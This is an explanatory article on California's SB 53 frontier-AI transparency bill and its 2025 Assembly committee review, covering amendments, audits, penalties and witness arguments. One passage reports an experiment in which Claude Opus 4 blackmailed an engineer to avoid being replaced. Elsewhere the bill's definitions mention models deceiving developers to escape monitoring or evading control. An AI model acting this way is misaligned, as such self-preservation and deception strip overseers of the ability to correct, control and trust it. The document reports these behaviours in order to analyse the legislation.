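# California's SB 53 in the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025

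## Why was SB 53 rewritten in July 2025, and what did it take from the Working Group report?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm DLA Piper, the act was likely to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

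Little of this was in the bill when the state Senate passed it in May 2025. Wiener added the transparency rules on 8 July, while the bill awaited a hearing in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee heard it on 16 July, becoming the first policy committee in either house to examine those rules. After further changes, the committee heard the bill again on 11 September, two days before the legislature gave it final approval.

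### The route through the second house

A California bill must pass both the Senate and the Assembly, and a Senate bill such as SB 53 goes through the Assembly second. In each house, a bill normally goes to one or more policy committees, which consider its substance, then to the Appropriations Committee, which considers its cost, and then to a vote of the whole house. Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis of what the bill would do, the arguments for and against it, and any changes the committee wants. Members then vote on whether to send the bill onward, with or without amendments. If the second house changes the text, the first house must approve the changes before the bill can go to the governor.

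Amendments can reach a bill at this stage in two ways. The committee can forward author's amendments, which the house adopts as a formality before returning the bill to the same committee, without any vote on their merits. The bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that Wiener's rewrite of 8 July took this path. The author can also negotiate amendments with the committee. Staff propose changes, the author accepts them, and members vote for the bill on the understanding that the changes go in. In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, Wiener described the amendments of 16 July as "jointly agreed upon" with the committee.

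SB 53 had passed the Senate and one Assembly committee before anyone could vote on its transparency rules, according to the dates in LegiScan. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee approved it 13-0 on 25 March, Senate Judiciary approved it 13-0 on 8 April, and the full Senate passed it 37-0 on 28 May. Assembly Judiciary approved it 12-0 on 1 July, a week before the rewrite. The committee analysis for 16 July correctly lists the Senate vote as 37-0, but no senator had yet voted on most of what the analysis describes. The Assembly had first referred the bill to Privacy and then Judiciary, but it reversed that order on 12 June. Otherwise, Judiciary might have been the first committee to consider the new text.

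### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's bill from the year before, SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was more ambitious. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the July analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols, put cybersecurity safeguards in place and build in a way to shut the whole system down before training such a model. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and revised the range of models covered. Companies renting out large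 computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) first argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would have applied stringent standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted any such law to be based on an "empirical trajectory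 analysis" of what AI systems can do.

In his message, Newsom still agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. In a statement from his office, Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

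### The Working Group and its report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers on guardrails for generative AI (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li had publicly opposed the bill, arguing in an opinion article that it would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024). She led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published the final version, the Working Group report, on 17 June.

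Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offered eight principles for legislators in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, without taking a position on any bill. They started with a dilemma from an international scientific review of AI safety. Rules made early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed if capabilities advance suddenly. They therefore favoured rules that generate evidence. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and they publish little of it. In a 2024 transparency index, the major developers averaged 34% on training data, 31% on risk mitigation and 15% on downstream impact.

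In the report's historical cases, tobacco companies suppressed research on the harm their products did, and oil companies had internal projections of climate change that policymakers never fully saw. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they drew from these cases a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies describe their own practices and others have some way to check them. The policy involved public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, independent assessment, and a system for reporting incidents after release. To decide which companies a rule should cover, they advised choosing thresholds that fit its purpose and including a way to change them.

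MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), a newsletter on state legislation, said that perhaps the most surprising thing about the draft report was how closely its principles echoed SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. The topics do overlap, since SB 1047 also covered safety protocols, outside audits and whistleblowers. But the report contains no counterpart to SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. That ban, together with the penalties for harm, made SB 1047 a bill about conduct as well as disclosure.

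### SB 53 before July

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, while the Working Group was still at work. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an archived copy of the text as of 5 March, has only two parts.

One part protected whistleblowers. A developer could not silence or punish an employee who told the Attorney General, federal authorities or a responsible colleague that the company's work posed a "critical risk", or that the company had made misleading statements about how it managed such risk. The text set the threshold for being a developer in dollars rather than computing operations. It covered anyone who had trained a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and usable across many tasks) with computing power worth at least $100 million at market prices.

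The other part of the bill was CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The bill set up a 14-member consortium only to design the cluster, if possible within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Even that depended on the legislature voting the money. Senator Scott Wiener had included the idea in SB 1047 and, before that, in SB 294, a statement of legislative intent, according to his office. The argument for it was that universities could no longer afford to study the largest models. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) quoted a newspaper report that Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 of the specialised chips used for such research, while Meta was aiming for 350,000. CalCompute was already in the March text, although MultiState presented it as a July addition.

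A bill of this kind drew little opposition. The Senate Judiciary Committee received none on time, which helps explain the unanimous votes that spring.

### The rewrite

In the CalMatters transcript, Wiener says he "incorporated aspects" of the Working Group's report into SB 53 after the governor vetoed SB 1047 and set up the group. The new text came three weeks after the final report. The political advantage is clear, though Wiener did not state it explicitly. Newsom had asked for a law with an empirical basis and had chosen the people to supply it, so it would be awkward for him to cite the lack of one again in vetoing a bill built on their advice.

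Events in Congress also partly explain the timing. Until the start of July, Congress was considering a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific rules. The US Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, MultiState reported. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group and one of three organisations formally sponsoring SB 53, linked that vote to the bill's amendments in a press release on 9 July. It also named voluntary commitments already made by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as a second source for the new rules. On this view, the bill required little of the largest companies that they had not already promised, and held their competitors to the same standards.

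Wiener summed up the difference from SB 1047 on social media as "No liability" and called the text a working draft. Under the bill, developers would face penalties for failing to publish or report, but not for harm their models caused.

### What the July 8 text required

The July 8 text applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the threshold counts all the operations in a training run. A machine performing 10^18 operations a second would take a little over three years to reach it. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at one point mistakenly gives the threshold as operations per second. SB 1047 and an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, had used the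 same threshold, which is ten times the one in the European Union's AI Act.

From 2027 the Attorney General would take over the definition and revise it every year. If the Attorney General concluded that less wealthy developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could also create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have to report this to the legislature and could not widen the definition himself. This was the only provision in the July 8 text that addressed Newsom's worry about small but dangerous models, and nothing in the text addressed his complaint about high-risk settings.

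The rest of the bill depended on the term "catastrophic risk". It meant a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's foundation model would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident or course of conduct. The harm had to involve one of four dangerous capabilities: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; committing what would be a serious crime, such as theft or extortion, with little human involvement; or evading the control of the developer or user.

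A large developer had three things to publish.

- **A safety and security protocol.** This was a standing account of how the company tested for catastrophic risk, what it did to reduce the risk, how it secured its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it would respond to an incident, and which of its models it left out and why. The company had to follow the protocol, and to publish any material change within 30 days together with a justification.
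- **A transparency report** with each new or substantially modified model, no later than release. It had to give the results of risk assessments, including those by outside contractors, and if the release would pose a catastrophic risk, the reasoning behind the decision to go ahead.
- **Assessments of risk from internal use**, on a schedule that the developer set for itself. These concerned models at work inside the company, where a model might get round the company's own oversight before any customer had touched it.

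According to staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill required developers only to explain whether and how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks. It set no safety standard, so a developer with weak practices would have complied by describing them honestly. The bill did prohibit materially false or misleading statements about these risks and their management. Developers could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they described the kind of information removed and kept the unredacted version for five years.

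Developers also had to report any "critical safety incident" to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering it. The term covered model weights being stolen or tampered with, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that caused injury or damage, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, except in a test designed to elicit such deception. Members of the public could also report incidents, but the Attorney General was required to review only the developers' reports.

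The rewritten bill kept the whistleblower rules and extended them to violations of the new transparency duties. Companies had to give monthly updates to employees who reported through an anonymous internal channel. If an employee showed that whistleblowing had contributed to a punishment, the company had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Only the Attorney General could sue over breaches of the transparency rules, and the bill left the amount of the civil penalty blank.

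### How much of it came from the report

Committee staff wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations" of the Working Group, a broader claim than Wiener's "aspects". Their analysis pairs quotations from the report with parts of the bill. The table lists their five main pairings and adds the date each part entered SB 53.

| Part of the July 8 text | Matching advice in the Working Group report | In SB 53 since |
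|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | Concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies already posed | March or earlier, as "critical risk" |
| 10^26 operations, with yearly revision by the Attorney General | Make thresholds adaptable, in their values and in what they measure | 8 July; the figure comes from SB 1047 |
| Protocol, transparency report and internal-use assessments | Disclose risks, mitigations and how the two relate; oversee internal use as well as release | 8 July |
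| Incident reports, mandatory for developers and open to the public | Combine mandatory reports by developers with voluntary reports by users | 8 July |
| Protection for employees who report risk | Consider protecting good-faith reports of danger even where nobody has broken a law | March or earlier |

Two of the five parts cannot have come from the report, because they were already in the text that AGORA collected on 5 March, nearly two weeks before the Working Group published its draft. That text includes the thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, the four kinds of danger (in slightly different words) and the protection for employees who report risk. On these points, the report supported what Wiener had already written.

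The match on marginal risk is also the weakest in substance. Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to ask whether a model adds to dangers that society already accepts from tools such as search engines. Committee staff argued that the four capabilities meet that standard, since a search engine can point a person to information on deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can compile it and guide the person through making one. The staff may well be right, but the definition itself contains no comparison with earlier technology, and "assist in a cyberattack" describes plenty of older software.

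The parts added in July borrow much more clearly from the Working Group report, in places including its wording. Bommasani and colleagues asked for clarity on how much time and depth of access outside testers get before release, whether the testers are independent, and any limits on what they may disclose. The July 8 text required developers to report the "time and extent" of that access, the testers' independence and the constraints on them. The report names three practical tests for a threshold: how early a company can know that it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The July 8 text directed the Attorney General to weigh the same three when revising the definition of a large developer. The report also contains a close parallel to the bill's requirement that companies explain how they guard unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders.

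SB 53's whistleblower provisions match the Working Group report less closely than the phrase "good faith" suggests. An employee who went to the Attorney General needed "reasonable cause" to believe there was a catastrophic risk or a violation. Good faith was enough only for reports made through the company's internal channel.

### Where the bill and the report part ways

The bill went further than the report in some respects, as a statute had to. It defined a catastrophe in deaths and dollars, set a 15-day deadline and included a civil penalty, none of which appears in the report. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately did not address enforcement when they discussed whistleblowers. CalCompute has no basis in their recommendations. They mention public computing power only in their summary of comments on matters outside the report's scope, where several respondents raised researchers' poor access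 to it.

The July 8 text went against the report's advice by relying on training compute alone. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that compute should not be the only threshold, because it predicts risk poorly, taking no account of how widely people use a model, and goes out of date quickly as training becomes more efficient. They thought it could serve at best as an easy first filter. The July 8 text had no other test until the Attorney General acted, and it dropped the $100 million training-cost threshold that SB 1047 had used alongside compute. The Attorney General's power to revise the definition lessens the conflict, but it did not extend to the list of reportable incidents, which the report had also suggested letting agencies expand.

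The bill also focused on only some of the risks in the report. Drawing on the international review, Bommasani and colleagues separated harms with established evidence, such as scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and breaches of privacy, from those where evidence was unclear but growing, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. The July 8 text was almost entirely about the second group. This focus is defensible because disclosure is most useful where the evidence is thin, which was the report's own reason for recommending it. But the bill did not reflect how much of the report's survey of risks concerned ordinary harms that were already happening.

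The July 8 text also left out several disclosures that the Working Group wanted. The report lists five main areas for transparency, and the bill covered three: safety practices, security practices and testing before release. It did not cover how companies acquire their training data, on which California had passed a separate law in 2024, or how people use the models after release, the area where developers scored worst. It had no safe harbour for independent researchers, who risk losing their accounts or facing legal action when they test a model for flaws in breach of a company's terms of service. Bommasani and colleagues considered outside assessment essential, but the bill only required developers to disclose to what extent they used it.

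## What did the committee's analysis argue, and what did its amendments change?

Committee staff also thought the bill needed outside assessment, and the audits they proposed became the most disputed of their amendments. John Bennett, a member of the committee's staff, prepared the 53-page analysis, *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), which gives the wording of each amendment and the reason for it. Wiener accepted all the amendments as the hearing opened, according to the transcript in *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (CalMatters, 2025). The Assembly added them to the bill the next day, producing the July 17 text, according to LegiScan.

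### Acting on incomplete evidence

Bennett started from the same "evidence dilemma" as the Working Group report, the choice between acting early on limited evidence and waiting too long. Bennett applied the dilemma only to risks on which scientists still disagreed, such as large-scale harm by malicious users and loss of human control.

The newest evidence for these disputed risks came from the spring of 2025. In one experiment, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model blackmailed the engineer. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for assisting serious cyberattacks.

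Bennett conceded that behaviour such as the blackmail had appeared only in research settings, and that experts disagreed considerably about the risk from deceptive AI. The statements by OpenAI and Google, which Bennett took from the Working Group report, are better evidence for a disclosure law. They show that developers were already measuring the abilities that worried legislators. No law required the developers to keep publishing the results.

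But Bennett did not think disclosure was enough by itself. The analysis argues that the public should not rely on developers to assess themselves without independent oversight, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. Most of the amendments follow from this view. They either made a company's statements specific enough for others to check or sent information to someone outside the company.

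### Capability thresholds

Bennett argued that the disclosures in the July 8 text might still reveal too little about what the models could do. Google and OpenAI had each set a level of dangerous ability in advance and then reported how close a model had come to it. The amendments added such levels, called capability thresholds, to the bill.

The amendments required a developer's safety and security protocol to describe the thresholds the developer used for dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risks, how it would assess whether a model had reached them, and what it would do in each case. The transparency report for a new model had to disclose whether the model had reached a threshold, what the developer had done as a result, and why the evidence supported the developer's conclusions. The marked-up text also required developers to give their reasons for releasing any model that needed a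 transparency report, a change Bennett did not explain. The July 8 text had required reasons only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk.

According to the analysis, outside experts could verify developers' reports by testing models against the same thresholds. Their ability to do so depends on how clearly a company states its thresholds and whether they can get adequate access to the model. The bill required "specific detail" in the protocol but set no minimum standard for a threshold and gave independent testers no right of access.

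The amendments also counted the first time a model reached a threshold as a critical safety incident, which the developer had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days. The other listed incidents, such as stolen model weights or a loss of control that injures someone, involve a failure or harm, but a model can reach a threshold without either. The new duty mattered most for models that a company used internally, because a transparency report was due only on release. It also gave companies a reason to set fewer and higher thresholds, since a cautious company with several low thresholds would report often, while a company with one very high threshold might never report.

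### The revenue test and the number of victims

Under the amendments, a developer that met the compute threshold counted as large only if its annual gross revenue had also exceeded $100 million in the previous calendar year. Bennett took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July, and said the aim was to protect smaller startups.

The analysis presents the revenue test as a response to the Working Group's doubts about compute as a measure of risk, but the test addresses only some of those doubts. Because it is an additional condition for coverage, it can only reduce the number of companies covered. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but few paying customers would be exempt, however dangerous its models were. Industry groups were already objecting that the bill judged risk by company size.

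Another amendment widened the bill by changing the definition of catastrophic risk. In the marked-up text, the number of people killed or seriously injured falls from more than 100 to more than 50. Bennett did not mention this in the synopsis, which still gives the figure as 100, or in the explanation of the amendments, which ends with a reference to "various clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The change is more than a cleanup because it halves a number in the bill's central definition. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September text for the Assembly floor, also gives the figure as 50, so it was not a misprint.

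The change affected much of the bill, because the protocols, the incident reports, the ban on misleading statements and the whistleblower protections all used this definition. But its practical effect was probably small, since a company can rarely predict the number of victims in a hypothetical attack precisely enough to distinguish 60 from 110.

### Shutdown, urgent warnings and yearly summaries

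The July amendments required developers to disclose, in the protocol, whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they owned and controlled. SB 1047 would have required developers to have that ability, but the amendments did not, so a company could comply by disclosing that it could not shut them down. The duty did not extend to copies outside a developer's control, because a company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them.

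Bennett also questioned whether 15 days was soon enough to report an emergency, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to receive the report. New York's legislature had just passed a bill with a 72-hour deadline. Bennett argued that if a company found that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon, law enforcement could respond faster and more effectively than the Attorney General. Under the amendment, a developer that discovered an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury had to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, as soon as practicable and within 24 hours. The report to the Attorney General was still due within 15 days. The analysis refers to critical incidents in general when explaining the amendment, but the amendment's wording is narrower, so the theft of model weights, for example, would normally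 require only the 15-day report.

The last change concerned who would learn what the reports contained. Under the July 8 text, only the Attorney General would have seen them, and Bennett worried that other officials who could act on a risk would never hear of it. The amendments required the Attorney General to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report, starting in 2027, with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents and whistleblower reports. They also allowed him to share individual reports with the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government.

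The same amendment exempted the individual reports from California's public records law, so the public would have to rely on the summaries. Because the bill covered so few companies, the Attorney General might have to leave a lot out of the summaries to keep readers from guessing which company had reported an incident.

### Penalties

The amendments filled in the missing civil penalty amounts, which depended on whether the company knew it was breaking the law and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

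| Violation by a large developer | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no such risk | $10,000, with a 30-day right to cure a first violation |
| Knowing with no such risk, or unknowing with such a risk | $100,000 |
| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million for a first violation, $10 million for any later one |

Under the right to cure, a company paid nothing for a first violation in the lowest tier if it corrected the problem within 30 days of hearing from the Attorney General. Publishing a late document counted as a correction. The California Chamber of Commerce had asked for at least 60 days.

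The amendments also extended the ban on materially false or misleading statements to a company's claims about following its own protocol, so a company that falsely claimed to have run its promised tests could be penalized for the claim itself. The lower penalties were unlikely to worry companies that, by Wiener's account, were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training models. Even the $1 million maximum for a first violation was a tenth of New York's.

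### Yearly audits from 2030

The audit amendment would have required every large developer to hire an independent third-party auditor at least once a year, starting in 2030. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) cited it as an example of the committee's additions. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill in September.

The auditor would have assessed whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol, and noted any passage too unclear to judge compliance. The company would have had to provide everything it had produced under the act, along with any other material the auditor reasonably needed. The audit team would have needed expertise in both corporate compliance and the technical safety of foundation models.

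The company had to keep the full report for five years but did not have to publish it. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary that fairly presented the outcome, for use in the yearly report to the legislature and the governor. Auditors who broke the rules faced penalties of up to $10,000.

Bennett delayed the start because the auditing industry was still young. People commenting on the draft of the Working Group report had pointed out that evaluators lacked common standards and struggled to get access to models, and other California bills on AI audits had raised similar concerns. Bennett answered that government should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces do not, and that four years would give the auditing market time to develop.

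The committee's analysis argues that accountability should not depend on a catastrophe, and cites a projection that by 2030 some models would be trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as models were in 2023. If that was right, several generations of much more powerful models would appear before the first compulsory audit, though a fixed date would give firms a reason to prepare.

### Did the Working Group's argument support these audits?

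Bennett quoted the Working Group report at length in favour of audits, but most of the quoted passages are instead arguments for letting many outsiders examine the models themselves. The group called third-party risk assessment essential because developers alone could not fully understand a new and fast-moving technology. It said outside evaluation could draw on thousands of willing people, whose varied backgrounds would help to expose blind spots and who would be free of commercial and contractual ties to the developer.

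Under the amendment, an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would instead check whether the company had kept its own promises. This arrangement lacks the numbers and variety that the Working Group valued, and it creates the kind of contractual tie the group wanted to avoid. The auditor could also report full compliance with a protocol that did little to reduce risk. Bennett wrote of an auditing industry that could judge whether developers used appropriate methods against catastrophic risks, but the amendment did not assign auditors that task.

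The analysis also exaggerates the report's oil industry example by stating that independent audits could have altered the course of the climate crisis. The Working Group claimed only that stronger outside assessment could have helped policymakers make more thoughtful decisions. An audit of whether an oil company had followed its own procedures would probably not have uncovered its climate projections.

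One of the quoted passages does fit the amendment. The Working Group wrote that public standards with third-party verification would let companies "demonstrate compliance with best practices" and make it obvious when a competitor fell short. There is also a good reason for compliance audits apart from the report, which is that without an auditor, the state would learn of a company breaking its own protocol mainly from the company itself or from an employee willing to report it. The check for unclear wording might have been especially useful, since nobody can show that a company has broken a vague promise.

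At the hearing, CalChamber's witness, Ronak Daylami, said the group was "heavily concerned" about the audits. She argued that, cost aside, nobody understood the technology better than its developers, so a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make it safer. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, later addressed the point about expertise without mentioning audits. She said the bill already relied on companies' knowledge because they would define their own safety protocols, publish them and then have to follow them.

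Bauer-Kahan's reply is a fairly good defence of this kind of audit, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised without understanding the model better than the developer does. Daylami's objection would be stronger against having outsiders judge the safety of the model itself, although the Working Group thought developers needed help with that too. Neither the analysis nor Bauer-Kahan addressed the cost.

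### What New York had actually passed

Bennett also cited New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state's legislature had passed in June. According to the analysis, the act required independent audits, which was "arguably the most significant difference" between it and SB 53. Daylami told the committee that the version New York had passed did not require such audits.

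Daylami was right that the bill Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate on 27 March 2025 required a yearly independent audit. The first amended version, print 6953-A, also required one. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that the audits would cause delay. The next version, print 6953-B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no audit clause and requires only that developers review their own safety protocols each year.

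Print B is the version that passed, as the law firm Hunton reported in *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) six days before the California hearing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

Bennett seems to have worked from the wrong version, since the footnote in the analysis links to print A. This would also explain why the analysis describes whistleblower protections and a $10,000 penalty for violating them, neither of which is in print B. The trade publication eWeek made the same mistake about audits in *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Bennett was right about the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

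The error weakened the case for the audit amendment, because Bennett had presented New York as a precedent when its legislators had considered yearly audits and then removed them. Gounardes later returned to the idea with a separate bill in the New York State Senate. That bill, on third-party verification that developers comply with their own safety frameworks, closely resembles the California committee's proposal.

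The comparison in the analysis also left out a more important difference. The RAISE Act, as passed, prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, unlike SB 1047, had no such ban.

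## What did supporters and opponents tell the committee in July, and how did members respond?

On 16 July, Wiener focused his case for SB 53 on how it differed from SB 1047. He told the committee that the earlier bill had relied on safety testing and liability, while SB 53 was "a transparency bill, not a liability bill".

This was a fair description, with two qualifications. The bill required a large developer to follow its safety and security protocol as well as publish it, so the Attorney General could seek penalties from a company for violating its own protocol or for failing to publish or report. The bill also preserved every right and remedy that people already had under other laws.

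The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each, according to the CalMatters transcript. The fuller arguments are in the letters reprinted at the end of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

### The case for the bill

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, writing with several allied groups, argued that the bill filled a gap in the law. The groups said developers themselves had warned that their systems could pose serious risks and had promised to manage them, but no law required them to tell the public how they did so or to report serious incidents. The groups acknowledged that the Working Group report endorsed no particular bill, but they matched SB 53 to its advice point by point. They traced other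 parts of the protocol to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose.

They also called the bill's demands minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. That makes the bill sound easy to comply with, but it also makes it less clear what a law would add. The best answer is that a company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it likes. Arguing for the other side, Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology trade association, also said that many companies were already investing heavily in safety, and that the bill ought to strengthen that culture.

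Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whose company built the program that became Google Docs, called AI development "as much alchemy as engineering" and said he had never seen a technology that its own builders understood so poorly. He argued that the state needed incident reports and protected whistleblowers to warn it, because nobody could predict when catastrophic risks would appear. That poor understanding would also limit what the bill could achieve, since a company cannot disclose a danger it has not noticed.

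Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action used her two minutes to discuss CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. She said Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips needed for AI while Microsoft had 1.8 million, and that this gap drew California's graduates away from public problems and into private companies. New York had already set up a similar consortium, Empire AI, where more than 200 researchers were working on subjects such as climate models and cancer diagnosis. Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told the committee that his group loved CalCompute but opposed the rest of the bill.

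The July analysis lists 40 entries in support, though three of them are Encode under different names. Supporters included the University of California, Common Sense Media and two union bodies. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and two other trade associations were "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if Wiener made the changes they wanted. No developer of frontier models had registered a position in its own name by then, but Anthropic announced its support before the September hearing.

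### Company size and model risk

CalChamber's main objection was that the bill covered developers based on their size rather than the risk of their models. Its letter, written with other trade groups, called the bill both too narrow and too broad. It argued that the bill would miss small companies, which could build models as capable as those of the largest firms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. Large companies, however, would bear the cost of accounting for models that posed little danger. Ronak Daylami, CalChamber's witness, reminded the committee that Newsom had raised the problem of small but dangerous models in his veto.

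Boykin objected more specifically that once a company had trained one model above the compute threshold, the bill applied to all its foundation models, including small, low-risk tools. He was right about the text, but a developer could exclude a model from its protocol by explaining why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. Under the amended text, the developer owed a transparency report only for models that the protocol covered. CalChamber objected to making companies justify these exclusions. But publishing an explanation is a light burden, and CalChamber itself said that nobody understood the models better than their developers.

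The Working Group report partly supports CalChamber's position on company size. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees. They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build an influential and potentially risky model, and added that such thresholds might catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. CalChamber quoted the passage in its September letter, which appears in the committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

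But the July 8 text, which CalChamber was criticising, had no threshold of this kind and used only the computing power needed to train a model as its test. CalChamber's July letter quoted the report's conclusion that compute, if used at all, works best as a first filter. CalChamber left out the next sentence, in which Bommasani and colleagues wrote that compute might still be the most attractive of the cost-based measures.

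The report's caution applies much better to the committee's own amendment, which exempted companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less. That exemption added the kind of company-level test that Bommasani and colleagues advised against, so CalChamber's objection was stronger at the end of the hearing than at the beginning.

CalChamber and TechNet both wanted the bill's coverage to depend on a model's capabilities. A company can estimate the computing power for a training run before it starts, but it learns a model's capabilities only by testing the model. Under a capability-based rule, it might therefore have to carry out a risk assessment to find out whether the law applied to it. A rule based first on compute and then on capabilities would avoid most of this problem and come closer to the report's idea of a first filter, though nobody at the hearing proposed it in those terms.

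In its letter, Chamber of Progress objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that was no longer in the bill, calling it arbitrary and saying it ignored the changing price of computing. That figure comes from the spring version of SB 53, archived by AGORA. The July 8 text had no dollar threshold, as MultiState pointed out at the time. The committee's $100 million figure refers instead to a company's yearly revenue. Chamber of Progress also warned of heavy paperwork for startups, although few startups could afford a training run above 10^26 operations, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars according to the bill's findings.

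### The definitions

CalChamber found the bill's three central terms (catastrophic risk, dangerous capability and critical safety incident) confusing and too similar. It also complained that the dangerous capabilities included things existing software could do, such as assisting in a cyberattack. Criminals were already using ordinary computers to attack infrastructure with ransomware. CalChamber wanted the definitions to follow the report's standard of marginal risk, and suggested leaving out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats.

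Committee staff answered part of this by noting that a dangerous capability counted under the bill only if it could contribute to mass casualties or to more than $1 billion in damage. In their view, the bill therefore covered only "the most dire situations". CalChamber conceded this limit.

But the amendments weakened the staff's answer. They required protocols and assessments of internal use to address dangerous capabilities as well as catastrophic risks, and the definition of a dangerous capability set no minimum number of victims. A developer would have had to explain how it judged whether a model could assist in a cyberattack of any size. The developer could still choose its own threshold, which limited the practical effect, but CalChamber was right that the list of dangerous capabilities needed tightening. CalChamber's proposal to drop cyber threats altogether went too far, given Google's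 warning about what its Gemini model might soon be able to do.

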